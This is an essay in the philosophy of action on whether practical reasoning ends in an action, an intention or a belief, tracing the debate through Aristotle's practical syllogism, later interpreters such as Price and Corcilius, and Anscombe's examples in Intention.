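# Does practical reasoning end in an action or an intention?

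## What the question asks and the answers given

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, whereas theoretical reasoning is about what is the case and ends in a belief. Philosophers of action have long disputed what practical reasoning ends in, often using small examples like this one. You want to keep reading, but it is getting too dark. You need the light on, and to turn it on you have to flip the switch. So you judge that you ought to flip it, form the intention to flip it, and flip it. The question is whether your reasoning ended with the judgment, the intention or the action.

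According to the action view, your reasoning did not end until you flipped the switch. Philosophers usually call this view the Aristotelian Thesis, because Aristotle seems to have been the first to state it, and Elizabeth Anscombe took it up again in *Intention* (1957). Brunero, in *The Conclusion of Practical Reasoning*, counts Philip Clark, Sergio Tenenbaum, Christine Korsgaard, Jonathan Dancy and Patricio Fernandez among its contemporary defenders. They can grant that people sometimes reason only as far as a belief about how they ought to act, but they count this as theoretical reasoning about a practical subject.

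Defenders of the intention view say the reasoning ends a moment earlier, when you form the intention, so you flip the switch after you have finished reasoning. Broome, in *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, reserves the name "practical reasoning" for reasoning that concludes in an intention. Fink (2013), in *What is (Correct) Practical Reasoning?*, argues for the same answer mainly by elimination, and Paul (2013), in *The conclusion of practical reasoning*, defends it against its critics.

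Joseph Raz and Robert Audi go back a step further. They hold the belief view, on which you were done once you believed that you ought to flip the switch, or that you had conclusive reason to. In a line that Brunero quotes from Raz, "the conclusions of practical reasoning, like the conclusions of all reasoning, are beliefs." If that is right, practical reasoning is ordinary reasoning about a special subject and needs no special kind of ending. (Brunero himself thinks it can end in either a belief or an intention, though not in an action.)

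The three camps can agree about everything that happened in the room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, they can even agree that practical reason includes some capacity to change one's intentions. The open question is whether people exercise that capacity by reasoning or in some other way.

### Concluding and merely stopping

"Conclusion" here means the point a piece of reasoning has to reach to be complete. Suppose the phone rings while you are still wondering how to get more light, and you never return to the matter. Your reasoning has stopped, but nobody would say that it reached a conclusion. The same is true, as Brunero notes, of someone who dies suddenly in the middle of a train of thought. The dispute is therefore over what a person must have done for the reasoning to count as finished, and knowing when it stopped would not settle that.

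*The Conclusion of Practical Reason* (Tenenbaum 2007) treats conditional conclusions as steps in longer reasoning, which ends only when the agent has settled on a course of action. Here is an example: no honest person becomes a millionaire just by chatting; I am an honest person; so if I intend to become a millionaire, I should do something other than chatting. This argument is valid and concerns action, but it leaves open whether I should do anything at all. The action view has to treat such arguments as incomplete, since otherwise they would refute it. But this standard for completeness isn't neutral, because a defender of the belief view will say that a person settles on a course of action after the reasoning is over.

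Tenenbaum also gives a case in which stopping and concluding are hard to distinguish. Larry wants to go out to dinner. At 11:45 he knows that he must ring the restaurant at 12:00 to reserve a table, and he forms the intention to do so. At 11:55 he dies. On the intention view, his death prevented the phone call but not the conclusion of his reasoning, which he had reached ten minutes earlier. Tenenbaum, who raises the case as an objection to his own position, answers that Larry never reached an unconditional conclusion. Most people will probably find the intention view's verdict more natural, so defenders of the action view need to justify theirs.

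### What a person does in reasoning, and what the reasoning is about

"Conclusion" is ambiguous in another way too. It can mean something a reasoner does or something a reasoner thinks. Small (2022), in *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, separates the two with a textbook piece of theoretical reasoning, which in a slightly shortened form looks like this:

| Act | Content | Role |
|---|---|---|
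| Believing | All humans are mortal | Premise |
| Believing | Socrates is human | Premise |
| Believing | Socrates is mortal | Conclusion |

The left-hand column lists a person's acts, and the middle column lists propositions, which have logical relations to one another. A deductive argument is valid if its conclusion would have to be true were its premises true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. ("All humans are immortal, Socrates is human, so Socrates is immortal" is valid but unsound.) An argument's validity or soundness doesn't make anyone believe its conclusion, since a person can accept both premises, fail to put them together, and have no view about Socrates's mortality.

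Some formulations in the literature need correcting in light of this distinction. In 1978 Raz listed the possible conclusions of practical reasoning as an action or attempt, an intention, and a "deontic statement", meaning a statement about what someone ought to do. Fink points out that the third item doesn't belong with the others, because a statement can only be the content of a conclusion, and the corresponding act is believing.

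The light switch example fits the same table up to the last row. You want to read, and that goal is your end. You believe you need the light on to read, so turning it on is a means to that end. Turning on the light is also the end for which you flip the switch, so the same thing can be a means to one thing and the end of another. A means is necessary if you cannot reach the end without it, and sufficient if it is enough to reach the end, even if something else would also have worked. Small cautions that taking a necessary means does not always make sense. You cannot drive to work without starting the engine, but there is no point in starting it if the garage door is stuck. Reasoning from ends to means is called instrumental reasoning, and most of the examples in this debate are of this kind.

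The belief view puts believing in the last row, with the content that you ought to turn on the light. The intention view puts intending there, and its defenders describe the content in different ways. For Broome, it is a proposition, that you will turn on the light, which you could also believe. Others would give it as a verb phrase, "to turn on the light", since what you intend is something to do. The action view puts turning on the light in the column of acts, where the other two views put an attitude.

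Clark proposes a milder version of the action view, on which the action is the conclusion in the sense that it is what the person, in concluding, intends to do. Someone who holds the intention view could accept this, which is some reason to suspect that it doesn't address the original dispute. Brunero worries that it muddles the comparison with theoretical reasoning, because it matches the act of believing with the content of intending. Tenenbaum, who holds the action view, rejects Clark's version on the grounds that the interesting claim was always that practical reasoning ends in doing something rather than representing something. Paul similarly asks whether the considerations a person has gone through support a particular action or an attitude whose content is a type of action. When someone turns on a light, for example, the particular action is this movement of this hand at this moment,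 but many different movements would have counted as turning on the light.

### Intending beforehand and intending while acting

The word "intention" also covers two things. A prior intention is one a person has before starting the action it is about, and an intention in action is one she is carrying out. McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, uses the example of someone on a kerb who intends to cross the street when the light turns green. Her intention is a prior one while she waits and an intention in action once she is walking across. A person can have an intention in action without a prior intention, because people do things intentionally on the spur of the moment.

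Philosophers disagree about how the two are related. John Searle held that when the light changes, her prior intention starts to cause new intentions, called intentions in action, which are directed at the movements of her limbs. On his view, the action consists of those intentions and the movements they cause. McDowell thinks this multiplies intentions needlessly. He holds that she has one intention throughout, to cross the street. It takes on a new shape when the time to act comes, provided that she knows the time has come, has not forgotten or changed her mind, and meets no obstacle. As she crosses, she has done more and more of what she intends.

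The intention view depends on this distinction. The view is easy to state for prior intentions, because Larry's intention to phone plainly exists apart from any phoning. But in cases that call for immediate action, there may be no prior intention for the reasoning to end in. Brunero is willing to say that it then ends in an intention in action, and he thinks this concedes nothing, since a physical action also requires the body to move. Tenenbaum thinks it concedes nearly everything, because the intention view was attractive for offering a conclusion that could exist even if the action never came, and an intention in action looks like an aspect of the action itself.

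Who has the stronger argument depends on which account of intention in action is right. If Searle is right, the intention and the movement are separate components, so Brunero can have the intention without the movement. For McDowell, saying that the intention has become an intention in action is just another way of saying that the woman has started to do what she intended. Brunero borrows McDowell's example, but he seems to need something closer to Searle's theory.

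### Three demands on an answer

Three demands run through the debate, and the trouble is that they do not all favour the same view.

One demand is that the conclusion must be something reasoning alone can reach. Broome put the point against the action view in a sentence that its critics often repeat: "Intending to act is as close to acting as reasoning alone can get us." Acting also takes physical ability. Some ways of using this demand against the action view are too easy. Fink defines reasoning as a process that leads from existing mental states to a new one, and he acknowledges in a note that this definition already rules out physical action as a conclusion. Nor is it enough to argue that reasoning is mental and action bodily. Schwenkler, in *How Can There Be Reasoning to Action?*, calls that "no good at all" as a reason. Some actions, such as calculating a sum, are mental, and if deliberation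 could end in imagining a quiet walk through the woods, he sees no good reason why it could not end in taking one. A defender of the action view can add that only intentional actions are candidates, and an intentional action is never mere bodily movement. These replies still leave Broome's own point, that whether you succeed in acting depends on things other than how well you reason.

The conclusion must also be practical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deliberation is practical in at least two senses: in its subject matter, because it is about action, and in its issue, because it moves people to act. The belief view easily accounts for the first sense but has more trouble with the second, since a person can believe that she ought to go back to work and still carry on with her novel. Fink turns the second sense into a test: the concluding state must be apt to lead to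 action without more reasoning, because if more is needed, the state was only another premise. An action trivially passes this test, and Fink thinks that intentions pass it too but that beliefs about what one ought to do fail.

Finally, the premises must support the conclusion. In the Socrates case, they do this by showing that the conclusion is true. But turning on a light is neither true nor false, and on most accounts neither is intending to turn it on, so anyone who rejects the belief view has to explain how premises can support an action or an intention. Schwenkler thinks this is the serious reason to doubt that reasoning can end in action, and a much better one than the objection about minds and bodies. Tenenbaum proposes a minimum requirement that both the action view and the intention view could accept: valid reasoning never leads from true beliefs and appropriate ends to a conclusion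 that no fully rational agent could accept. This requirement rules out some reasoning, but it doesn't explain how a premise can support an action.

A belief about what one ought to do easily meets the first and third demands but has trouble with the second. An action meets the second, since nothing is more practical, but has trouble with the first. The intention view is appealing largely because it seems to compromise least on these demands, though, like the action view, it still needs an account of how reasoning supports its conclusion.

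### Why the answer matters

If the action view is right, when you flip the switch you are exercising reason in the same sense as when you come to believe that Socrates is mortal. If either of the other views is right, flipping the switch looks more like an effect of your reasoning, one that also depends on your arm working. The difference affects how to describe failure. When someone intends to do something and then does it badly or not at all, her reasoning may be at fault, or she may have reasoned perfectly well and then lost her nerve or physical control.

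It also affects where a theory of practical reasoning should begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* traces a family of recent theories to one argument that their defenders mostly leave unstated. Practical reasoning is working out what to do, and doing something is acting, so the structure of action should show which forms practical inference can take. Anyone who thinks that reasoning ends in an attitude will want to object to the second step, because a person might finish working out what to do before doing any of it.

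There may be room for an intermediate position. Luthra (2013) agrees with the intention and belief views that acting is not part of practical reasoning. Yet he holds that our success as practical reasoners depends constitutively on physical abilities, such as the ability to put one foot in front of the other, and that our activity as free and rational beings consists in bodily action as well as thought. This position gives up the action view but keeps much of what made it attractive. Its defenders must then explain what makes bodily action rational, if it is not the conclusion of reasoning.

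## Aristotle's walk and cloak: the first statement of the action view

The action view gets its usual name from one page of Aristotle's short treatise on how animals move. In *De Motu Animalium, Chapter 7*, he asks why action sometimes follows thought and sometimes does not, and answers by comparing acting with drawing a conclusion. Someone who considers two premises about unchanging things, the kind the sciences study, grasps the conclusion at once. When the premises concern what to do, he writes, they "result in a conclusion which is an action."

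Aristotle's simplest example is a man who thinks that every man ought to walk and that he himself is a man, and who immediately walks. Scholars call this pattern a practical syllogism, after the two-premise arguments of Aristotle's logic. In a second example, the man thinks that no man should walk, and he immediately stays where he is. Keeping still counts as an action here, so Aristotle cannot mean that the conclusion is always a bodily movement.

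The cloak takes longer:

1. I need a covering, and a cloak is a covering, so I need a cloak.
2. I ought to make what I need, and I need a cloak, so I must make a cloak.
3. If there is to be a cloak, there must first be B, and if B, then A. So I start with A.

A and B stand for preliminary steps, such as buying wool. Aristotle applies the word "action" to the end of the second step of the reasoning, "the conclusion I must make a coat is an action," though one would expect him to say that the action is doing A. This conclusion looks like a judgement, and the man who reaches it still has some thinking to do. Much of the disagreement about the chapter goes back to Aristotle's sentence.

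Aristotle uses the same pattern in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* while explaining weakness of will. His example is someone who believes that everything sweet ought to be tasted and sees that this thing is sweet. These two combine into a single opinion. If they were theoretical, his soul would have to affirm the conclusion, but because they are practical, "it must immediately act," in W. D. Ross's translation. Tasting seems to take the place that affirming has in the theoretical case.

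But in F. H. Peters's translation, which appears in Standard Ebooks' *Book VII*, the man puts the conclusion into practice, and Peters adds the conclusion in brackets: "this is to be tasted." In this version, the man first reaches a judgement and then acts on it. The bracketed words are Peters's own, and they are part of the reason a reader who relied on his translation would find the belief view in the passage.

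### "Straightaway" and "if nothing prevents"

The word "straightaway" (*euthus* in Greek) appears in nearly every example. Price (2016), in *Choice and Action in Aristotle*, notes that Aristotle uses it for the relation between the premises and the action, and takes it to exclude both a delay and any intervening cause. If nothing comes between thinking the premises and walking, the conclusion can only be the walking itself.

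This is good evidence for the action view but not conclusive, since an effect can follow its cause immediately without being part of it. In the next chapter, Aristotle writes that a man thinks he should go forward and goes forward at practically the same time. The thought sounds like a judgement that accompanies the movement. Martha Nussbaum, who edited the treatise in 1978, avoids this difficulty by taking the thought to be the general premise.

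Aristotle's other qualification is that the man walks, or stays put, only if nothing prevents or compels him. Likewise, the man in the *Ethics* who must taste is able to act, and nothing prevents him. This seems to help the opponents of the action view. A man tied to a chair can also think that every man ought to walk and that he is a man. He seems to reach the same conclusion as the man who walks off, but to be unable to carry it out. If so, the conclusion must be something that both men have, such as a judgement or a choice.

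Price borrows a reply from Klaus Corcilius, another scholar of the treatise, who takes the qualification to mean only that, once the premises are in place, action follows unless something interferes. On this reading, it doesn't describe a man who has drawn his conclusion and is then prevented from acting. This fits a passage in *De Anima*, Aristotle's treatise on the soul, where, as Price notes, the two premises produce the action and no conclusion is mentioned. The *Ethics* is less helpful, because there the man acts once the two premises have produced a single opinion, and an opponent can say that this opinion is the conclusion. At best, then, the reply removes a piece of evidence against the action view. Aristotle never says what, if anything, the man in the chair has concluded, so later philosophers have had to argue about prevented action themselves.

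### Deliberation ends in choice

In Book III of the *Ethics*, Aristotle describes deliberation as ending in a choice (*prohairesis*), which he defines as deliberate desire for things in one's own power. A person begins with an end she wishes for, looks for a means to it, then for a means to that means, and so on until she reaches something she can do directly. If she needs money and cannot get any, she gives up. She can wish for immortality, or for a certain athlete to win, but she can choose only what she thinks she can bring about herself.

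Aristotle distinguishes choice from belief. He notes that we choose *to get* something good, whereas nobody believes *to get* anything, and that we praise choices for being correct but beliefs for being true. Price concludes that one chooses an act in preference to other acts and for the sake of some goal. Choice, so described, sounds much like an intention, so the intention view also seems to find support in Aristotle.

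But not every practical syllogism can conclude in a choice. A soldier who stands his ground in a sudden alarm has no time to deliberate. On Price's account of Aristotle's standard view, he acts intentionally and in character but without choice, because choice requires deliberation. The same should be true of the man who goes for a walk. Aristotle remarks that someone who thinks walking is good for a man does not stop to consider that he is a man. He walks for a reason but hasn't deliberated, so his conclusion isn't a choice in Aristotle's sense.

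Price thinks that the practical syllogism is one of the products of deliberation. Suppose a generous man sees a woman in need and wants to help. He may think of several ways of helping, find that some are impracticable, compare the drawbacks of the rest, and decide to escort her home. The options he rejected are part of his deliberation, but the syllogism includes only the steps of the one he chose: to help, I should escort her home, and to do that, I should offer her my arm. "Should" here means only that the step serves the goal of helping. The man need not think that helping her is the best thing he could be doing.

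### Price: concluding as starting to act

Price doubts one weaker reading of Aristotle's claim and rejects another. On the first, the conclusion is an act, in the sense of something that can be done, and it becomes an action when someone does it. This is close to Philip Clark's milder version of the action view. Price finds it tempting but doubts that the Greek word order allows it, because Aristotle sets "the conclusion" and "the action" side by side as one thing. Price also rejects David Charles's proposal that only the subject matter of the conclusion is identical to the action, because he thinks it replaces a paradox with a truism.

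Price's own solution is that drawing the conclusion is already starting to act. When the man concludes that he should make a cloak, he also chooses to make one, and from then on his thinking about steps A and B is part of making it. Price imagines visiting a friend who is bent over drawings and calculations and says, "Come back later—I'm making a cloak in a new style." The friend may not have cut any cloth yet, but it would be pedantic to correct him. If making a cloak can begin in this way, Aristotle can call "I must make a cloak" an action even though the man still has to work out what to do first. The man also keeps thinking after he starts working with his hands, because he has to adjust what he does to how the cloak is coming along.

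Price finds support in a change to the Greek text. Nussbaum's edition has "I should make a cloak" just before the disputed sentence, while Oliver Primavesi's has "he makes a cloak." In Primavesi's version, Aristotle reports that the man is making a cloak, and then says that the conclusion, "I should make a cloak," is an action.

The interpretation also depends heavily on how one translates *archē* in *De Anima*, where Aristotle writes that the last step of practical thinking is the *archē* of action. If the word means "starting-point," the thinking may be over when the action starts, and the action merely follows from the conclusion. Price prefers "beginning," as in the beginning of a journey, which is already part of the journey. His translation makes the sentence consistent with the cloak passage, though the sentence alone does not settle the matter.

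Price's reading concedes more than a strict defender of the action view would like. He writes that a conclusion may fail to be an action through incapacity or interference, so the conclusion is an action only when nothing goes wrong. Sudden paralysis might prevent a man from ever starting to make the cloak, while a later interruption would mean that he was making a cloak but never made one. Price also concedes that action is more closely connected with choice than with judgement; the judgement belongs to the action only because it comes with the choice.

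A defender of the intention view could reply that the man has then reasoned his way to a choice, and that Price has extended the word "action" to cover it. Price responds by comparing choice with McDowell's intention in action. Choosing to make a cloak turns into making it, just as the intention of the woman on the kerb changes form when she starts to cross. If choice and movement were separate components, as on Searle's account, it would be hard to see why concluding should count as more than the last event before the action.

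### Is the syllogism only an analogy?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), Corcilius argues that Aristotle wanted the chapter to give a single explanation of how all animals, including insects, move themselves, not an account of how people deliberate. One of its examples fits any thirsty animal: appetite supplies "I want to drink," the senses supply "this is drink," and the animal immediately drinks. For Corcilius, one premise of a practical syllogism stands for a desire, and the other for perceiving or thinking of something within reach that would satisfy it. Together they set off a movement, much as two theoretical premises lead a thinker to a conclusion. On this reading, when Aristotle calls the action a conclusion, he is describing what triggers the movement, not what human reasoning ends in. Morel (2008), in *Practical Syllogism in Context*,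 also places the chapter in zoology and denies that the necessity with which the action follows is logical.

Price agrees that in animals without reason, acting is only analogous to reasoning. In people he thinks it is more than that, and his evidence is the example of the man who doesn't stop to consider that he is a man. If acting merely resembled reasoning, Price argues, there would be no difference between a premise the man considers and one he passes over.

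Casanova (2009), in *Una reconsideración del De Motu Animalium y el silogismo práctico*, draws the opposite lesson from the same lines. He argues that Aristotle is discussing what people do *without* reasoning, as when a driver on a familiar route stops at traffic lights while thinking about something else, so words like "premise" and "conclusion" must be metaphors. This is plausible for the walk and the drink but not for the cloak, because a man who works back from the cloak to B and from B to A seems to be reasoning. Corcilius accepts that the cloak example involves deliberation, and holds only that the same trigger operates at the end of it.

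Casanova himself holds that deliberation ends in a judgement. He compares it to a court, where the judges deliberate and reach a verdict, an honest judge then decides in accordance with it, and only after that do officials carry out the orders. He also argues from weakness of will. I know that I should get up at a certain hour and that it is now that hour, so I conclude that I should get up, but I still stay in bed. Aristotle says in Book VII that some people deliberate and then, because of their emotions, fail "to stand by the conclusions of their deliberation." If those conclusions were actions, it is unclear what these people would be failing to stand by.

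This text is probably the most awkward for anyone who attributes a general action view to Aristotle. Price prefers to explain weakness by saying that desire makes the person miss a premise or lose his grasp of it. That might explain why he doesn't act, but someone who loses his grasp of a premise *after* deliberating seems to have had a conclusion for a while without acting on it. But the passage doesn't establish Casanova's view either, because people can also fail to stand by a choice.

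The cloak may also not be a good example of practical thinking. Müller (2018), in *Practical and Productive Thinking in Aristotle*, contrasts practical thinking with the productive thinking used in crafts, which has the form "if this is to be made, that must be done first." He lists the cloak passage among his examples of productive thinking. A recipe for a cloak is the same for everyone, and knowing it doesn't make anyone sew. The same knowledge could be used to take a cloak apart, so a desire or choice has to direct it. If Müller is right, the third step of the example cannot lead to action on its own. Price can accept this, since on his account the man has already chosen to make the cloak before he starts working out how.

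### What the texts commit Aristotle to

Aristotle explicitly says that the conclusion is an action, and he repeats it in the same passage, so it can hardly be a slip. He holds at least that when someone has the relevant desire and sees how to satisfy it here and now, she needs no further step of thought in order to act. If Price is right about the cloak, Aristotle also holds that a person can begin an action while still working out how to carry it out. Neither claim implies that deliberation always ends in action, and his remarks on choice and weak-willed people suggest that it doesn't.

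Aristotle also takes no position on intentions for the future. In all of these examples the time to act has already come, unlike in the case of Larry and his noon phone call. Price observes that Aristotle either lacks our concept of intention or never makes it a theme. Extending the action view to cases like Larry's goes beyond these passages. Anscombe took a good deal from them, but she had to supply her own account of how premises support an action.

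## Anscombe's Vitamin X: premises that show the point of an action

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, explains how premises can support an action with an example about pigs' tripes. A man reasons like this:

1. Vitamin X is good for men over 60.
2. Tripes have a great deal of it in them.
3. I am a man, and I am over 60.
4. There are some tripes here.

He then takes some, perhaps saying "So I'll have some" as he does.

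Anscombe thinks nobody would be tempted to say that the premises prove this last line. Small notes that they prove at most that the food in front of him is good for him insofar as it is rich in Vitamin X. That could be just as true of a man who doesn't eat the tripes because he is full or took a vitamin pill at breakfast.

A stronger first premise would close the gap. If men over 60 had to eat everything they saw that contained Vitamin X, it would follow that the man must eat the tripes. But Anscombe thinks that general premises strong enough to do this are insane. Her example is that every human being needs to eat all the dry food he ever sees. Prohibitions can be both strict and sane, but they imply only that one must not do certain things.

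The other obvious repair is to turn the last line into a judgement, "I ought to have some." Anscombe accepts that people reason to such judgements. Her example is that everyone with money ought to give to a beggar who asks, this man is a beggar and is asking me, and I have money, so I ought to give him some. But she counts this as ordinary reasoning towards the truth of a proposition, and she denies that reasoning is practical just because it is about action. For example, if John leaves Chartres at about five and drives the sixty miles to Paris at sixty miles an hour, he will get there at about six. That conclusion is about what someone will do, and it could turn out false, but reaching it doesn't involve working out what to do.

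This counts against the belief view only if there is some other kind of reasoning that "practical" could describe. Raz, who holds the belief view, thinks there is something wrong with relying on the premises of any valid argument, theoretical or practical, while refusing its conclusion. But there need be nothing wrong with accepting all four premises and walking past the tripes. So Anscombe has to explain how the premises support eating the tripes if they don't prove anything about it.

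### Eating as a conclusion

For Anscombe, the conclusion is the taking of the tripes. In the second edition of 1963, she calls it "an action whose point is shewn by the premises." The premises show that eating tripes is a way for the man to get something that is good for him. The words "So I'll have some" only accompany the conclusion. Small explains that an action has many descriptions, and that these words give the one under which the premises show its point. In eating, the man may also be emptying the dish and annoying the cook, but the premises show no point in either.

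The same four lines can also be what Anscombe calls an idle practical syllogism. A lecturer who reads all four to a class draws a conclusion only in words. The premises are "on active service" when a man eats because of them.

Anscombe is less strict about this than some later defenders of the action view. *Reasons for Action and Practical Reasoning* (Alvarez 2010) quotes her 1974 remark that the conclusion is "an action or decision" and takes up the suggestion. Alvarez thinks that when the time to act is now, deciding consists in acting, so the reasoning isn't complete until the person acts. When the action lies in the future, the reasoning can conclude in a decision, which the person carries out later. On that view, Larry may well have reached a conclusion before he died, though Tenenbaum denies that he did.

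Anscombe also needs a standard for doing this kind of reasoning well. Her later essay "Practical Inference" bases one on the distinction between validity and truth. The goodness of the end, she writes, has the same role in practical reasoning as the truth of the premises has in theoretical reasoning. A poisoner can therefore reason validly even though his end is bad.

Small is doubtful that the parallel holds for the tripes. Suppose that the man wants to be healthy, that this is a good thing to want, and that all four premises are true. Eating the tripes may still be a bad idea, because they are high in cholesterol or belong to someone else. So the premises show at most that eating them is good as a way of getting the vitamin. This is much less than a proof, but it is a kind of support that an action can have, and the action view needs there to be such a kind.

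### The Jersey cow

Many philosophers would say that the tripes example lacks a premise about what the man wants. According to Alvarez, they take the basic form of practical reasoning to be "I want to do this, I believe that doing that is a means to it, so I shall do that." Anscombe rejects this form. A farmer might say that she wants a Jersey cow and that Hereford market has good ones, so she'll go there. For Anscombe, the statement about what the farmer wants is not a premise, and her reasoning is just that Hereford has good Jerseys, so she'll go there.

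The wanting still matters. Small points out that someone who was trying to ruin the farm might avoid Hereford for the very same reason, and that without any aim involving Jerseys a person would have no practical use for the fact. But the farmer's wanting a cow is what directs her use of the premise. It isn't one more fact for her to reason from. Small sets out the result in a form close to his table about Socrates:

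| Act | Content | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting | To buy a Jersey cow | Objective |
| Believing | Hereford market has good Jersey cows | Premise |
| Acting | Going to Hereford market | Conclusion |

A fact about what one wants can be a premise, but that premise is different from the desire that moves one to act on it. In "Practical Inference", Anscombe considers someone who wants to kill her parents and consults a psychiatrist about it. Her wanting to kill them is one of the facts she reasons from, while her desire to be rid of the trouble moves her to act on those facts. Adding "I want to be rid of it" to the premises would not replace that second desire, because someone could accept that fact about herself and still need an aim before she did anything about it.

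The agent's end also determines where the reasoning can stop. Alvarez recounts another of Anscombe's cases, in which a chain of premises establishes that a bottle contains something poisonous to humans. The facts about the bottle are the same whether the agent is planning suicide or murder, but the last premise will be "I am a human" in the first case and that the intended victim is human in the second.

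Anscombe thinks that people can have something as an end only if they see some good in it, though they may be wrong about that good. If you keep asking someone what he wants a thing for, he must eventually mention something that makes it desirable, which she calls a desirability characterisation. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, gives the example of a man who is queuing to get tickets so that he can ride a roller coaster, which is fun. Having fun isn't a further thing he will do once the ride is over, and anyone who asked what he wants fun for would have misunderstood him.

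Anscombe also restricts practical reasoning to cases in which the person calculates how to get something that the action does not immediately provide. "He killed my father, so I shall kill him" gives a reason for killing but contains no calculation, so it isn't practical reasoning in her sense. Alvarez says the same about a woman who goes skiing because it is healthy and fun. If the woman's doctor has told her to do something relaxing to lower her blood pressure, and she goes skiing for that purpose, she has reasoned. On Anscombe's account, then, many actions done for reasons are not the conclusions of any reasoning.

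### The man at the pump

Anscombe denies that the man in the tripes example has to recite four premises to himself before he can eat. An example ten sections earlier in the book shows why. A man is moving his arm up and down (A, in her lettering), and by doing so he is working a pump (B). By pumping he is refilling the water supply of a house (C), and since the water is poisonous, he is thereby poisoning the people inside (D).

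Anscombe thinks that this is one action with four descriptions, each related to the next as means to end. Asking the man why at each step brings out this order. He is moving his arm to pump, pumping to fill the tank, and filling the tank to poison the household. The question doesn't apply to things he doesn't know he is doing. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, imagines spraying a lawn with grass killer that he believes is weed killer. If asked why he is spraying the lawn, he can answer that he wants to kill the weeds. If asked why he is putting grass killer on it, he can only say that he didn't know he was.

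Someone planning the murder would go through the same order in reverse. He wants to poison them, he can do that through their water, and he can reach their water by pumping. Anscombe says she recognized this order as Aristotle's practical syllogism only after reaching her results. The syllogism describes "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions," and would in general be "quite absurd" as a description of actual mental processes. People who lie down on a bed do not first tell themselves that they are human and that beds are good for resting on.

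The order is not simply whatever the man says it is. To be doing one thing in order to do another, he must at least think that the first could lead to the second. In an example of Anscombe's that Millgram mentions, nobody can be going upstairs to fetch a camera that he knows is in the basement. And suppose the man at the pump knows about the poison but announces that he is only doing his job. Perhaps that is true, but he cannot make it true just by telling himself so. Millgram takes the lesson to be that an intention is the form of an action, and not a separate mental item that accompanies it. (That claim has large consequences for theories of agency, which Davidson's work brings out.)

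This gives the action view a reply to Casanova's claim that talk of premises is only metaphorical when someone acts without stopping to think. Small argues that a practical syllogism represents more than what the agent could have thought. The man at the pump knows that he is pumping in order to poison the household, even if he is thinking about his lunch. The order in which an agent's thoughts occur doesn't matter either. The man who eats the tripes may have noticed them first and remembered his health afterwards.

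Fink would not accept this, since reasoning in his sense produces a new mental state, and the man at the pump may have formed none that day. To some extent, he and Anscombe are discussing different things. Anscombe's means-end order also gives the action view only limited support. It explains how an action can have the structure of a piece of reasoning, but it doesn't show that only an action can. If the man had lain awake the night before with his plan complete, his intention would already have linked the same four descriptions in the same way. Anscombe herself holds that what she says about intention in present action also applies to intention for the future.

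### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe has another reason for connecting the action with the reasoning. The man can say that he is pumping, and what for, without looking, whereas an onlooker would have to watch his arm and find out where the pipe goes. Anscombe calls the man's knowledge "practical knowledge", a term she takes from ancient and medieval philosophy, and also "knowledge without observation". According to *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, the two terms describe the same thing from different angles.

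Anscombe illustrates the idea with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up word for word the same. But if the detective's list doesn't match what is in the basket, the mistake is in his record, whereas if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he did.

Practical knowledge bears on the conclusion of reasoning because, as Anscombe says, we can understand such knowledge only by first understanding practical reasoning. The man at the pump knows that he is doing one thing for the sake of another, which is what his practical syllogism would set out. If his pumping were merely an effect of his reasoning, as a blush can be an effect of an embarrassing thought, we would expect him to have to find out that it was happening. In her late paper *Practical Truth* (1993), Anscombe similarly says that to choose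 a means is to choose it *as* a means, so wanting the end is part of the decision.

An opponent can say that the man knows his intention directly but knows by observation what is actually going on. Anscombe considers this division and rejects it, but one can see its appeal. Suppose there is a hole in the pipe and all the water is running out on the hillside. The man will still say that he is filling the tank, and he will be wrong. Anscombe raises the same difficulty about someone who directs a building project without seeing it, and whose orders may not have been carried out. The comparison with the shopping list explains where the mistake lies in such cases, but not what the man knows while the water is running down the hill.

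### The plant food in both directions

In 1974 Anscombe returned to the subject in "Practical Inference", an essay on the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. One of her examples, as Small presents it, has two premises. If plants are given certain substances, they will grow spectacularly, and if the substances are in the soil, the plants will be given them. Two people can make use of this:

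| Reasoner | Starts from | Concludes by |
|---|---|---|
| A forecaster | Believing that the substances are in the soil | Believing that the plants will grow spectacularly |
| A gardener | Wanting the plants to grow spectacularly | Putting the substances in the soil |

The forecaster reasons from the soil to the growth, while the gardener reasons from the growth she wants back to the soil. Both rely on the same two conditionals, and the logical relation between these is the same whoever uses them. Anscombe concludes that practical reasoning differs from theoretical reasoning mainly in "the service to which these considerations get put," so she sees no need for a special logic of practical reasoning, such as the one Anthony Kenny had proposed. A forecaster could also use such premises to work out what must have happened to last year's crop, but a gardener can use them only for what she can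 still affect.

If use is what makes reasoning practical, whose use must it be? Anscombe imagines someone who says that she wants to get a message to a man by four o'clock, and that it won't reach him unless her subordinate takes it. She gives her subordinate the message and he goes. Anscombe thinks he draws the conclusion by going, even though he may neither share her aim nor believe what she said. Small finds this hard to accept. The subordinate presumably has an aim of his own, such as keeping his job, and if he had none it would be unclear why he went. In the supposed theoretical counterpart, someone would believe a conclusion on the basis of premises he did not believe, which hardly looks like inference. Small seems right, and if he is, the reasoning must serve an end of the person who acts.

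### Did Anscombe change her mind?

Anscombe thought that she had changed her view. She says in the essay that she must make amends to Aristotle, whom she had blamed for calling the two kinds of reasoning just the same when she "wanted to say it was a completely different form." But the change seems to have been gradual. Sandis (2016), in *Anscombe's Intentions*, compares the early printings of her book. In 1958 it still contained the claim that Aristotle had found a completely different form of reasoning. In 1963 she replaced this with the milder "a difference of form" and added the remark about premises on active service. So she was already describing the tripes example partly in terms of use eleven years before she wrote that the whole difference was mainly one of "service."

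Small distinguishes the view that practical reasoning is practical because it has a special form from the view that it is practical because people use it to achieve an end by acting. He reads Anscombe as moving from the first view to the second, though he thinks her remarks leave open how far she changed her mind. By 1974 she says it "seems a matter of indifference" whether one speaks of different kinds of inference.

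Anscombe probably changed her explanation but kept most of her description. In the passages that Small discusses, she doesn't retract her claims that wanting is not a premise and that a person can draw a conclusion by acting. The gardener concludes by putting something in the soil, just as the man with the tripes concludes by eating.

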